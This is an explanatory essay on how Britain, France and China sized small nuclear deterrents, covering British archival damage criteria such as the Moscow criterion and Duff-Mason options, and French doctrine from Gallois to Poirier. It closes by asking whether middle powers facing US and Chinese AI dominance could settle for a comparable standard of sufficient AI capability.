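# Minimum deterrence in Britain, France and China, and whether middle powers could rely on sufficient AI capability

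## How a small nuclear force can deter a large one, and why AI middle powers are interested

Minimum deterrence means deterring attack with the smallest nuclear force that can retaliate with damage the attacker will not accept. Britain, France and China have each relied on some form of it for most of the time since their first nuclear tests, in 1952, 1960 and 1964. None of them tried to match the far larger arsenals of their adversaries, which were the Soviet Union (later Russia) for all three and also the United States for China.

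Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by changing what it expects to happen if it does. Deterrence by denial convinces the adversary that its attack would fail, for example because the border is fortified or air defences can stop most bombers. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would do the adversary more harm than a successful attack would be worth. Small nuclear forces deter almost entirely by punishment. France in the 1960s could not have stopped a full Soviet attack, but it could threaten to destroy Soviet cities in return.

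That threat works only if some weapons survive the attacker's first strike. Retaliating with the surviving weapons is called a second strike. An attacker can try to prevent one through counterforce, which means attacking the other side's weapons and command systems rather than its cities and industry. Counterforce explains much of why the superpowers built so many weapons. A state that plans to destroy its rival's missiles needs more warheads whenever the rival builds more missiles, so parity, or rough equality of forces, becomes a natural goal for both. A state that plans only to retaliate against cities has less reason to keep pace, because its number of targets doesn't grow when its rival builds more missiles.

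In *Minimum Nuclear Deterrence Research*, a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Giles, Cleary and Ledgerwood (2003) attributed the three countries' restraint to a mix of economic, technical, political and strategic causes, and thought it hard to say which mattered most. None of the three could spend much more on nuclear weapons without sharply weakening its conventional forces or its economy. A few thermonuclear warheads, which are far more powerful than the fission bombs dropped on Japan, could threaten a large share of an adversary's population and industry. Planners in each country concluded that more weapons added nothing once a certain level of damage was assured. Each country, as Giles and colleagues put it, "made a virtue of its limitations". A government that cannot afford a larger arsenal has an incentive to say that it does not need one, so its claim that a small arsenal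 is enough is weak evidence for the doctrine.

Specialists also dispute the name. Giles and colleagues thought "minimum deterrence" was imprecise and preferred "deterrence at low levels of nuclear weapons". Some readers take the shorter phrase to mean indiscriminate strikes on cities, but actual plans varied more than that. French planners targeted cities throughout the Cold War. British planners concentrated from roughly 1950 to 1955 on the Soviet nuclear forces that threatened Britain, and returned to targeting cities only as those forces grew too large to attack. China seems to have targeted a mixture of cities and military bases, adding targets as its missiles' range increased.

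The word "minimum" also wrongly implies a known quantity. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the Chinese government declares that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level national security requires. That declaration is compatible with 200 warheads or with the roughly 620 that China now has. The term is still standard, and it does no harm if it means that a state sizes its force by the damage it must be able to do, regardless of how many warheads its adversary holds.

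### The core calculation

The logic fits on one line. Let G be what the attacker expects to gain, D the damage that retaliation would do to it, and p the probability, in the attacker's own estimate, that the retaliation happens. The threat deters the attack when

p × D > G

If the prize is worth 10 to the attacker and retaliation would do damage worth 200, the expected loss exceeds the gain whenever the chance of retaliation is above 10/200, or 5 per cent. An attacker that puts its chance of escaping retaliation at 94 per cent should still hold off, because a 6 per cent chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of 12.

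The size of the attacker's arsenal doesn't directly affect this calculation. A state with 40,000 warheads would suffer as much from losing its ten largest cities as it would with 400. Its extra weapons help only if they lower p, either by destroying the victim's weapons before launch or by frightening the victim's leaders out of retaliating.

The probability p is the product of three chances: that the victim's leaders choose to retaliate, that enough of their weapons survive, and that enough of those get past the attacker's defences, which strategists call penetration. If the attacker puts these chances at 50, 40 and 50 per cent, then p is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, and the expected loss of 20 is twice the prize. If the attacker then builds defences that cut the chance of penetration to 20 per cent, p falls to 4 per cent and the expected loss to 8, which is less than the prize. The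 attack is now worthwhile, even though the victim has as many weapons and is as willing to retaliate as before.

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing figures such as 10 and 200. Nobody has a scale for comparing the value of a province with several million deaths. The deterrent depends on how the attacker's leaders would compare them, and the defender has to guess this. The guesses have differed enormously. Giles and colleagues report that French planners in the 1960s wanted to be able to kill as many Soviet civilians as France had people, about 45 million, while Chinese strategists later speculated that the United States would not risk a single city.

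The calculation also treats a 5 per cent chance of losing 200 as equal to a certain loss of 10. Real leaders may refuse even a tiny risk of ruin or, if they are desperate, accept a large one. The calculation also assumes that the attacker loses nothing by waiting. If the attacker's leaders believe that waiting will lose them 30, perhaps because they expect the other side to strike first, the threat has to outweigh 40 instead of 10, and the required probability of losing 200 rises from 5 to 20 per cent.

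The value of p also depends on what the attacker is after. A threat to use nuclear weapons is easier to believe in response to an invasion of one's own country than to the seizure of a distant island. This may be why British and French thinking, as Giles and colleagues found, gave so much weight to "sanctuary", the protection of the homeland against major aggression.

For a small force to deter a large one, then, five things have to hold:

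1. Some level of damage is unacceptable to the adversary, meaning that it would forgo any gain from attacking in order to avoid it, and the smaller state is able to inflict that much.
2. The adversary believes that the smaller state might carry out its threat.
3. Enough of the smaller state's weapons survive a surprise attack.
4. Enough of the surviving weapons get through the adversary's defences.
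5. The adversary's later advances, for instance in missile accuracy, surveillance or missile defence, do not undo any of this.

The list does not include parity. Strength on one requirement can also make up for weakness on another, since very great damage can deter even when its probability is small. The requirement about later advances is the difficult one for a state with little money. A government can meet all the others in one decade and fail them in the next, with no change in its own forces, because a richer adversary has kept spending. Giles and colleagues found that Britain, France and China all worried about missile defences for this reason.

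### The arsenals compared

The gap between large and small arsenals was widest during the Cold War. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimated that the world total passed 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. They also estimated that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, had built about 97 per cent of the more than 125,000 warheads produced since 1945.

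| State | Warheads, 1985 | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23,368 | 3,700 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 38,582 | 4,400 |
| Britain | 350 | 225 |
| France | 360 | 290 |
| China | 222 | 620 |

The 1985 figures come from *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, a table on the website Atomic Archive. The 2026 figures come from Kristensen and Korda, who count warheads in military stockpiles but not retired ones awaiting dismantlement. All the figures are approximate, and the Chinese one for 1985 is the least certain. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, an older series by Norris and Kristensen reposted by the Indian disarmament group CNDP, gives 425 for that year. Norris and Kristensen halved their estimate of the Chinese arsenal between 2005 and 2006 because they had new information. They did not suggest that China had scrapped 200 warheads.

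According to the table, the Soviet Union had about 110 warheads for every British one in 1985, and Russia now has about 20 for every British one. The United States had about 105 for every Chinese warhead in 1985 and now has six for every Chinese one. The gap with Britain and France narrowed entirely because of Soviet and Russian cuts, as the British and French stockpiles are also smaller than in 1985. Britain, France and China have all recently increased their stockpiles or allowed for increases.

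Stockpile totals overstate how many warheads a country could use to retaliate after a surprise attack. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, and an attacker could hope to destroy any others in port. Of China's 620 warheads, Kristensen and Korda think that perhaps 34 are deployed with operational forces, an estimate they call very uncertain. The rest are in storage and would need some preparation before use. Deterrence depends on how many warheads an attacker expects to face after striking first, which may be a small fraction of the total in the table.

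### Goldstein's thesis

Much of deterrence theory was based on the two superpowers, which could afford large forces and elaborate protection for them. Avery Goldstein, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Deterrence and Security in the 21st Century* (2000) that Britain, France and China are a better guide to what other states will do. He expected nuclear deterrence to keep attracting less powerful states that cannot match their adversaries' capabilities. The strategic and economic pressures on such states resemble those on the three smaller powers far more than those on the superpowers.

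Goldstein also argued that badly outgunned states can rely on deterrence without meeting two requirements that theorists usually impose: that the retaliatory force be invulnerable, and that its leaders could rationally choose to use it once deterrence had failed. He suspected that these requirements reflected the superpowers' experience, or perhaps only their aspirations, more than the logic of deterrence. The inequality gives his view some support, because p can be well short of certainty if D is large enough. An attacker has a reason to stop if it suspects that a few weapons might survive and that an enraged government might fire them.

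There are reasons to hold the thesis tentatively. Britain planned its nuclear strikes jointly with the United States from the late 1950s, and Giles and colleagues thought that knowing American plans allowed it to stay at or below 200 deployed strategic weapons. A state without such an ally might need more. They also urged caution in extending the three cases to new nuclear states such as North Korea, since context and culture had produced real differences even among the three. Moreover, all studies of deterrence rely on a record of attacks that did not happen, and an outside observer cannot easily tell whether a small arsenal deterred an adversary or the adversary never wanted to attack.

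### The AI middle powers

AI middle powers are advanced economies other than the United States and China that do not lead in the most capable AI systems. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea are examples. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines them more broadly, as any country that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aims to influence how AI develops and how governments regulate it. It concludes that no middle power can feasibly compete with American and Chinese spending, and that most countries cannot achieve complete technological independence.

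AI middle powers depend on systems that another government can switch off. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the American company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan 2026). The interruption was short, but it affected allies and rivals alike. *Locked in*, by the British think tank IPPR, now treats the loss of critical systems as a realistic possibility for the United Kingdom. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the danger as dependence turning into subordination, in which a country keeps its formal sovereignty but loses practical control over the systems its defence, health services and industry run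 on. Middle powers can hardly build an equal alternative. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, while the European Union's programme of AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) aims for a total of about 30 billion euros of public and private money.

The nuclear cases interest such countries because Britain, France and China also could not match the leading nuclear powers, but found a standard of sufficiency that did not require them to. Whether AI offers a comparable standard depends on what a country needs its AI to do.

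Earlier research that applies nuclear history to AI has mostly drawn on other parts of that history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the nuclear precedent to draw lessons for AI, and those concerned with strategy rely heavily on the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Critics of the analogy argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect, and private firms do much of its development. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it helps to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defence of a modest goal. A nuclear deterrent works without being fired, but a country wants AI models chiefly to use them, and a model good enough to threaten with may not be good enough to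 run a hospital or defend a power grid.

For decades, China thought it needed to threaten less damage than Britain or France did to deter an attack, and in 2003 Giles and colleagues estimated that it had at most 24 intercontinental missiles. In AI, however, China is one of the two leaders. A South Korean government count cited by Brookings lists 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. The South Korean or French government can therefore study China's nuclear restraint as a precedent for its own position, even though China is one of the powers whose technology it fears depending on.

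## How much damage is unacceptable: the British attempts to fix a number

A government that plans a small nuclear force has to decide how much damage its adversary would find unacceptable. British officials tried to settle on a figure several times between the 1950s and 1982, and many of their papers are now public. In *Unacceptable Damage*, John Ainslie (2013) reconstructed these attempts from those papers. Ainslie wrote for a disarmament campaign and opposed the weapons he studied, but he quotes the documents at length, so readers can check many of his conclusions. Government censors have removed some of the most important numbers.

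The figures assume that Britain would retaliate alone. British forces also had a part in NATO's plans, which according to SIPRI covered more than 18,500 targets during the Cold War, but the Ministry of Defence paid little attention to those plans when it decided what to buy. Britain also lacked the means to meet the American standard. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara declared in 1964 that deterrence should include a threat to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population (roughly 50 million people) and half of Soviet industry.

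### JIGSAW and the idea of breakdown

In January 1956 Lord Mountbatten, the head of the Royal Navy, set up a group from all three services to study the effects of nuclear war. In 1959 it took the name Joint Inter-Service Group for the Study of All-out War, or JIGSAW. Its members thought a count of the dead understated what an attack would do, since many more people would be affected than killed. They looked instead for the point at which a society stops functioning, which they called "breakdown".

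They looked for that point in the Second World War by comparing how much destruction Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan had suffered and whether each had broken down. They decided that Japan had already broken down before the atomic bombs fell. They concluded that a nation would break down if an attack affected half of its total population or three-quarters of its urban population. They counted everyone in a city as affected once the attack had destroyed 30 to 50 per cent of its buildings.

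Estimates of how many warheads this would take varied enormously, with the highest at 17,670. JIGSAW thought Britain would have to detonate 300 to 500 one-megaton warheads, each with more than 60 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, to affect three-quarters of the Soviet urban population. For half, 100 to 200 might be enough. Another study found that eight warheads would break down the Leningrad region, and scaled this up to at least 150 to 200 for the whole country.

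Some of this spread came from the choice of threshold, which was a judgement that modelling could not settle. The historical evidence was also thin. It came from four countries in a long and mostly conventional war, and the group was using it to predict how the Soviet Union would respond to nuclear destruction inflicted within hours. A 1971 Ministry of Defence paper called the first British attempts to work out how many weapons the country needed "largely guesswork".

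### From forty cities to five

The ministry never tried to buy as many weapons as JIGSAW's work implied. In 1959 the British Nuclear Deterrent Study Group, a committee considering the future of the force, chose 40 cities as a compromise between JIGSAW's estimates and a common view among officials that no sensible Soviet government would think any territory worth the loss of Moscow, or perhaps of Leningrad. In August it asked JIGSAW to model an attack with 44 one-megaton weapons: four on Moscow, two on Leningrad and one on each of 38 other cities. JIGSAW calculated that the attack would kill 38 million people.

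The committee's own chairman, Sir Robert Scott, thought 40 cities excessive and the choice of number arbitrary. He proposed 10. The Royal Air Force, whose bombers then carried the British deterrent, thought 10 was too few, while the Treasury wanted a low number to save money. Cabinet ministers settled on 15. In Ainslie's account, nobody in this argument produced new evidence about what Soviet leaders feared.

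In 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which draws on all the British intelligence agencies to prepare assessments for ministers, made a more systematic attempt. It ranked Soviet cities by awarding points for population, administration, economic importance, military command posts and telecommunications. It deliberately left out psychological, technical and political factors, which was odd because the question was what Soviet leaders would find unbearable. The committee judged that the loss of 20 major cities would be an unacceptable blow. It added that Soviet leaders might reasonably think even the certain loss of the five biggest would leave them at "an unacceptable disadvantage" against the United States.

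The five-city figure depends on the rivalry between the superpowers. A Soviet Union that had lost Moscow, Leningrad and three other cities would still exist, and its armed forces might be largely intact. But it would have fallen far behind the United States, and a 1972 Ministry of Defence study explained that Soviet leaders would be unwilling to accept such a setback in their effort to overtake the Americans. Britain could therefore threaten less damage than it would have needed against a country with no rival. The argument is strongest if the United States stays out of the war with its cities intact. If the superpowers have already devastated each other, the loss of five more Soviet cities makes less difference to their relative standing.

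Both figures turned out to match what one or two of the Polaris missile submarines that Britain arranged to buy from the United States in December 1962 could destroy. Each submarine carried 16 missiles, and planners in 1965 expected 13 of them to reach their targets. One submarine could thus destroy Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities, and a second could destroy 13 more. The five-city standard, which officials called the "Moscow criterion", therefore required one submarine on patrol, and the 20-city standard required two. In 1964 the head of the navy argued unsuccessfully for a fifth submarine, using the 20-city figure. In 1969 a government paper described the seven to ten cities that one submarine could destroy as enough for a deterrent "of some significance", though with a narrow margin.

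Hermann Bondi, the ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser, went lower still in 1971. He suggested that the loss of Riga or Odessa might be quite sufficient for the defence of Britain alone. Protecting West Germany would take more, perhaps a serious chance of destroying Moscow. One official asked whether Bondi would want to explain to the French that Britain had designed its force for a 50 per cent chance of destroying Riga. Another doubted that losing a couple of western cities would change the Soviet Union's standing against the United States. Bondi revised his paper to say that Britain needed to pose something between a severe threat to such cities and a serious risk to Moscow.

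### What counted as destroying a city

All these standards relied on a definition of a destroyed city, and the ministry adapted JIGSAW's. Its planners wanted to do enough damage for a city to break down "as a functioning community", rather than to flatten it or kill a fixed number of people. In the early 1970s they took this to require severe structural damage to half the buildings and the deaths of half the population.

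A 1971 study of future air force weapons explained how to turn that into a requirement for warheads. Data from Japan and from later nuclear tests indicated that where 30 to 50 per cent of people were casualties, a similar share of houses were severely damaged and larger buildings were moderately damaged. Causing that much damage takes a blast pressure of 5 to 6 pounds per square inch above normal. From a warhead's yield, a planner can work out how far from the explosion the blast will reach that pressure, and so how many warheads it takes to cover enough of the city.

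In 1977 the ministry considered lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 per cent, and by 1978 it had done so. Officials estimated that an attack at the new level would kill at least 40 per cent of the people in the city outright. Another 15 per cent might need hospital treatment and 15 per cent might have light injuries. In a city of one million, that would mean at least 400,000 dead and perhaps 300,000 injured. They assumed that the attack would come without warning and that the warheads would explode in the air at the best height for blast.

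The lower threshold made it easier for a given force to meet any criterion based on the number of cities destroyed. An attack that wrecked 45 per cent of a city would have missed the threshold in 1976 but met it in 1978, with no change in the weapons or in the Soviet Union. Both thresholds lay within the 30 to 50 per cent range that JIGSAW had drawn from wartime experience, so the evidence gave little reason to prefer either.

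Planners also worried that Soviet citizens might survive in shelters. They studied an attack on Leningrad with warheads that exploded on the ground, which would halve the area of damaged buildings but produce far more radioactive fallout. In nearly still air, 55 to 60 per cent of the city would receive a dose that would kill most people there. The planners concluded that shelters could not protect people adequately as long as Britain kept the option of exploding warheads on the ground.

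### The Duff-Mason options

By 1977 some ministers, including the Foreign Secretary, David Owen, doubted that Britain needed to threaten Moscow at all. Denis Healey, the Chancellor, disliked the rising cost of Chevaline, an upgrade meant to get Polaris warheads past Moscow's missile defences. In October Owen, Healey, Prime Minister James Callaghan and Defence Secretary Fred Mulley ordered a study of whether the Moscow criterion was still valid. Officials turned it into a study of what a successor to Polaris should be able to destroy. Sir Antony Duff of the Foreign Office led that work, and Ron Mason, the Ministry of Defence's Chief Scientific Adviser, led a companion study of the possible weapons. Ministers received the combined Duff-Mason report in December 1978.

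Duff's group measured unacceptable damage in two ways. It could be damage that outweighed whatever the Soviet Union would gain by removing Britain from the international scene or seizing its resources. Alternatively, it could be damage that undermined the Soviet Union's ability to compete with the United States and China for a considerable period, which was the reasoning of 1962 with China added. The group then offered four sets of targets:

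- the political and military command centres in and around Moscow, including underground bunkers;
- Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities, each damaged to the point of breakdown;
- ten cities other than Moscow, damaged to the same degree;
- 30 targets outside Moscow, with one warhead on each.

The group thought command centres the surest deterrent and the four cities the next surest, but believed that any one of the sets would be adequate. It ranked command centres first partly because the Soviet government had spent so much on protecting them, which suggested that its leaders valued them highly. The group explained in an annex how it had calculated the breakdown of a city, but it did not explain why it had chosen sets of four and ten cities. Ainslie suspects that its members looked back at earlier proposals, since four was close to the five cities proposed in 1962, and in the mid-1970s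 the ministry had considered attacking ten cities other than Moscow.

### Owen's million and Quinlan's reply

Owen had prepared an alternative. In a letter to Callaghan in December 1978, he doubted that an attack on Britain alone, which he called a "limited prize", would tempt Soviet leaders to risk even one large city. He proposed that being able to kill one million people anywhere in the Soviet Union would be more than adequate.

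Michael Quinlan, the senior policy official at the Ministry of Defence, called this "a strike of relatively modest proportions" and pointed out that the Duff-Mason options were about ten times as destructive. His two main objections were that allies and adversaries would compare a much lower British standard with France's and with Britain's own earlier one, and that the scale of the threat should bear some relation to the 20 million Soviet civilians who had died in the Second World War.

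The military's policy staff repeated the argument from history in 1979, adding that the Soviet Union had inflicted almost as many casualties on itself between 1930 and 1950. Censors have removed the number of deaths the staff thought necessary, but Ainslie suggests it may have been 10 million. Defence IQ's *Trident Strike Needed 'To Kill 10M Russians'* also gives 10 million, but as an upper limit, based on Ministry of Defence papers from the 1970s.

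The wartime comparison is weaker than it looks because the Soviet Union suffered those losses after Germany invaded it, when the alternative was conquest. Its leaders fought on, but that does not show they would have accepted even a twentieth of such losses to gain something they could do without. The memory of the war might also have made them more cautious. Quinlan's point about the French standard concerns Britain's reputation, which could affect whether others took the British force seriously but is little help in judging how much damage Soviet leaders would tolerate.

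Owen had no better evidence about Soviet leaders, though he was right to ask what they stood to gain. His lower figure also required them to be more confident that Britain would retaliate. If an expected loss of 500,000 lives was enough to deter an attack on Britain, a threat to kill one million would work only if Soviet leaders put the chance of retaliation at 50 per cent or more. A threat to kill 10 million would work even if they put it at 5 per cent.

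The four ministers met on 21 December and found all of Duff's options "unnecessarily exacting". They thought that destroying fewer than ten cities, not including Moscow, might suffice, but they did not settle on a figure. Margaret Thatcher's government inherited the report in May 1979.

### Targeting leaders instead of the population

The new Defence Secretary, Francis Pym, argued that a threat to the Soviet central government would deter more reliably than a threat to population centres. In July 1980 the government published its case for buying the American Trident missile. Quinlan drafted the document, which described the targets as "key aspects of Soviet power". He later said he had chosen the phrase for ethical reasons, to avoid a commitment to attack cities as such.

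The change would have saved fewer lives than the wording suggests. Steve Fetter and Sébastien Philippe's *Distinction Without a Difference* (University of Maryland, 2025) compares the two kinds of attack. Fetter and Philippe drew up representative lists of leadership and population targets from the Duff-Mason report, other archives and open sources, then used software to simulate nuclear attacks on each list and estimate the civilian deaths. In the simulations, the attack on the population killed 13 million civilians, while the attack on the leadership killed between three and ten million and left large areas uninhabitable for decades.

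The leadership figures are high because most of the command centres were in or near Moscow and many were underground. Ainslie found that attacking them would take about twice as many warheads as any other Duff-Mason option, and the warheads would have to explode on the ground, which produces much more fallout. British planners counted the deaths as part of the unacceptable damage. The policy staff's 1979 paper listed "great collateral damage" alongside the loss of government control among the things that would make the Soviet position unacceptable.

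Fetter and Philippe conclude that the scale of the harm undermines the claim that leadership targeting was ethical. Janina Dill and Scott Sagan, in their introduction and conclusion to the journal issue that carried the study, disagree that the change of targets made no moral or legal difference. They note that the British decision drew on the view that unintended deaths are less blameworthy than intended ones, and on a bet that Soviet leaders valued their own lives and their control of society above their citizens' lives. The study's own estimates partly support them, since at the low end leadership targeting would have killed ten million fewer people. But three million deaths is still three times what Owen thought more than adequate, so the change of targets did not bring the British threat down to his level.

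### Did the weapons determine the criteria?

Writing in 2004 about the early years of the British force, Quinlan himself conceded that officials had only occasionally tried the logical method of starting with the deterrent required and deriving the number of weapons from it. Their usual method "amounted to assessing what the existing or intended force could do" and then asking whether that was enough.

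Ainslie argues that the same was true later, and the Trident decision is good evidence for this. An internal navy review had chosen the Trident C4 missile in 1977, before Duff's group began work. Officials then kept Duff's report from Owen and Healey for six months. During that time Callaghan approved another year of spending on the Chevaline upgrade, even though a senior Treasury official had warned that the report raised doubts about it by treating targets outside Moscow as adequate. By the time Owen and Healey saw Duff's criteria, Mason's group had already used them to compare weapons and concluded that Trident C4 was the best ballistic missile available.

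The arguments also changed as the preferred missile changed. In 1978 the Duff-Mason report counted the C4's ability to attack command bunkers as a major advantage. By July 1981 the US Navy was moving to a more accurate missile, the D5, and Mason wanted Britain to do the same. He now said that the C4 was not accurate enough, because it would need four warheads to destroy a bunker and the D5 would need only one. The ministry preferred the D5 mainly to keep the same missile as the Americans, and the D5's usefulness against bunkers was a secondary argument.

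Richard Mottram, an official in the ministry, complained in October 1979 that his colleagues seemed "mesmerised" by the command-centre option, although Duff's group had found every option adequate and existing British missiles could not hit the bunkers. He wrote in the margin, "Does Polaris deter?" In December ministers chose the C4, apparently without deciding which damage criterion it had to meet.

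Cost also mattered. The ministry's scientists calculated that an attack on the command centres would take 27 or 28 C4 missiles. This required two submarines at sea and a fleet of five, which the Chiefs of Staff recommended. The Treasury resisted, and in June 1980 ministers decided to proceed with four, with an option on a fifth. If the government had been convinced that it needed the surest deterrent on Duff's list, it would have paid for the fifth submarine.

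The criteria still affected the choice of weapon. Mason's group found that cruise missiles, which Owen favoured, would probably fail all of them, and this helped to rule cruise missiles out. Had ministers adopted Owen's figure of one million, the cheaper, less capable cruise missiles might have looked good enough. Officials who already preferred Trident therefore had a reason to want a demanding criterion.

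American planners had used a damage criterion for the opposite purpose, to limit their arsenal. Such a number can help to do this even if nobody can prove that it is the right one. Henry Rowen, in his introduction to Henry Sokolski's collection *Getting MAD* (2004), explains that McNamara's standard grew out of efforts to resist the US Air Force's requests for thousands of Minuteman missiles. McNamara's staff worked out a level of damage large enough to seem sufficient, allowed for losses in a Soviet attack, and used the result to justify a limit well below what the air force wanted.

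Defenders of the British approach can reply that deterrence never needed an exact figure. The adversary decides what is unacceptable, and Soviet leaders had no reason to tell London their limit and may not have known it themselves. Britain only had to be able to do damage that they could plausibly regard as too much. Duff's group took this view when it called four quite different sets of targets adequate, and so did Bondi when he gave a range instead of a single figure. The serious mistake would have been to threaten too little. If the true threshold was one million deaths and Britain could cause ten million, it had wasted money but was still safe.

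This is a good answer to the claim that the policy could not work, but it does not justify the size of the force. British officials and ministers thought that anything from one million to 38 million deaths might be enough, and a range that wide could justify almost any arsenal a government wants or can afford. Quinlan acknowledged the problem in May 1979, when he wrote that many in the ministry thought 30 single-warhead strikes "doubtfully adequate, though the point cannot be proved".

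### The French and Chinese standards

France and China set different levels from Britain's. The French standard was that the damage from retaliation should at least equal France's value to the attacker, an idea that the strategist Pierre Gallois developed into a general theory. The French planners' figure of 45 million Soviet deaths was several times what Duff's group later thought adequate against the same adversary. Chinese planners thought far less was enough, a few cities or, in the later view that Giles and colleagues recorded, only one. The two standards can't be converted into each other. If Chinese planners in the 1960s had copied the French and threatened as many deaths as China had people, the figure would have been some 700 million, more than the populations of the United States and the Soviet Union combined.

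## Whether the threat is believed: French theory, British dependence and the American objection

A threat deters only if the adversary sees some chance that the smaller state will carry it out. A small nuclear state's threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably bring the state's own destruction. If the Soviet army had reached the Rhine in 1975 and the French president had ordered the destruction of Moscow and Leningrad, the Soviet Union could have killed most of the French population in reply. France would already have been losing the war, but the order might have ended its existence as a country within a day. A Soviet planner could reasonably have concluded that no president would give such an order.

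A threat to retaliate is easier to believe if the attacker has already destroyed the victim's cities, because the victim's leaders then have little left to protect and may retaliate out of anger or duty. It is hardest to believe when the attack is conventional or limited and the victim still has its cities to lose. A superpower could answer a limited attack with a limited nuclear strike and keep thousands of warheads in reserve. Britain and France had too few weapons for a long exchange of such strikes.

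### Gallois's answer

The best-known French answer came from Pierre Gallois, an air force colonel who had helped to write NATO's nuclear strategy in 1953 and 1954. In April 1956, two years before Charles de Gaulle returned to power, Gallois spent an evening discussing nuclear strategy with him. He published his theory in 1960 as *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire*. Bruno Tertrais, in his history of French doctrine in Sokolski's collection, thinks Gallois did more to popularise these ideas than to invent them. But Gallois pushed them further than anyone else. His case for "deterrence of the strong by the weak" rests on three premises.

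The first is that retaliation need only do more damage to the attacker than the victim is worth to it, which strategists call proportional deterrence. France was worth less to an attacker than the United States, so it could deter with a smaller threat. Taken literally, this threat is too small, because if the damage only equals the attacker's gain, the slightest doubt about French resolve makes the attack attractive. French thinking soon moved towards a larger threat. In 1960 Gallois required only that the destruction cancel the attacker's expected benefits, but a year later he was calling the two "incommensurable", and de Gaulle used the same word in 1964. Tertrais concludes that proportionate deterrence had become disproportionate.

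Gallois's second premise is that a nation will run any risk when its survival is at stake. A threat to start a nuclear war over a colony or a trade route would be absurd, but a French government might start one if France itself were invaded. Gallois thought democracies could practise deterrence only for an "absolutely vital cause". He wanted retaliation to be as automatic as possible, with no room for a graduated response.

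The third premise is that no country will accept destruction for the sake of another. De Gaulle agreed, and asked one of his ministers whether he could imagine an American president condemning tens of millions of Americans to death to honour a treaty. The United States had declined to rescue French forces at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954 and had opposed the British and French operation at Suez in 1956. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach American cities, which gave Washington a much stronger reason to stay out of a European war. Gallois concluded that nuclear weapons had made alliances obsolete, and he even came to see some merit in the spread of nuclear weapons.

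The second and third premises are in tension. Gallois doubted the American guarantee because a president would not sacrifice his own country for something less than its survival. But a French president facing a conventional invasion would also be choosing between a terrible loss and national destruction. France survived defeat in 1940 and four years of occupation, but it might not have survived a nuclear war. The theory therefore works best against an attack that would destroy France anyway. De Gaulle seems to have seen the problem. According to Tertrais, he avoided promising, even in private, to answer a conventional attack in the same way as a nuclear one.

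### The warning shot and the vague line

French writers have called four officers, Gallois, Charles Ailleret, André Beaufre and Lucien Poirier, the "generals of the apocalypse" (Fried 2026, *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*). Ailleret contributed more to the weapons than to the theory. He lobbied for the bomb inside the army, supervised the first French test and led the armed forces from 1962. Fried credits him with the doctrine of *tous azimuts*, under which French weapons should be able to strike in any direction, not only eastwards, but Tertrais shows that de Gaulle was already using the phrase in private by 1962. Beaufre, who had held senior NATO posts, disagreed with Gallois about alliances and thought a French force would deter best as part of a wider Western front.

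Poirier looked for options between doing nothing and destroying Soviet cities. In the late 1960s France was preparing to give its army short-range nuclear weapons, which Poirier wanted to use to "test" an invader. A Soviet force would have to bring up much larger forces to advance against troops with these weapons, and so would reveal whether it meant to conquer France. If it kept advancing, France would fire a nuclear warning shot. Poirier intended this as a political message, whereas General Michel Fourquet, Ailleret's successor, wanted the strike to do as much military damage as possible. French policy wavered between the two views for several years. By 1977 the government had settled on a single "final warning" that would do significant military damage but was mainly meant to signal that massive retaliation would come next.

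The warning makes the threat more believable by dividing one decision into two. A president who would hesitate to destroy Moscow might be willing to strike an advancing army, and Soviet leaders would then have proof of French resolve and time to stop. There can be only one warning, because the Soviet Union could match a series of limited strikes and still have thousands of weapons when France ran out. For the same reason, Poirier argued, a small power has to threaten its full retaliation as a single blow. Fried describes the warning as still "unique" and "nonrenewable" in current doctrine.

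However, a president who fired the warning shot would have shown only that he was willing to use one nuclear weapon against soldiers, not that he was willing to lose Paris. The Soviet Union could also have answered with a limited nuclear strike, and the president would then have faced the original choice under worse conditions.

French governments have also avoided saying exactly what they would use nuclear weapons to protect. They speak of "vital interests", which include French territory but have no published boundary. An adversary therefore can't be sure how far it could safely go, and has to allow for some chance of nuclear retaliation even when it attacks something France might not defend that way. De Gaulle at first publicly stressed the defence of France alone, but in secret instructions in 1964 he told his commanders that France should feel threatened as soon as an enemy entered West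 Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands or Luxembourg. The drawback of keeping the boundary vague is that countries that might be covered can't tell whether France would protect them.

### The objections of McNamara and Aron

The United States, France's main ally, made the most forceful attack on these ideas. Robert McNamara, the US Defense Secretary, told NATO ministers in Athens in May 1962 that independent allied nuclear forces were a mistake, and he repeated the case in public a month later. McNamara's "No Cities" Speech (1962) described a new American strategy for nuclear war, which aimed to destroy the enemy's military forces and spare its civilians. Soviet leaders would then have a reason to spare Western cities, since the United States would still be able to destroy theirs. The plan needed strict central control, because if Britain or France destroyed Moscow in the first hour, the Soviet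 Union would have little reason to spare Western cities.

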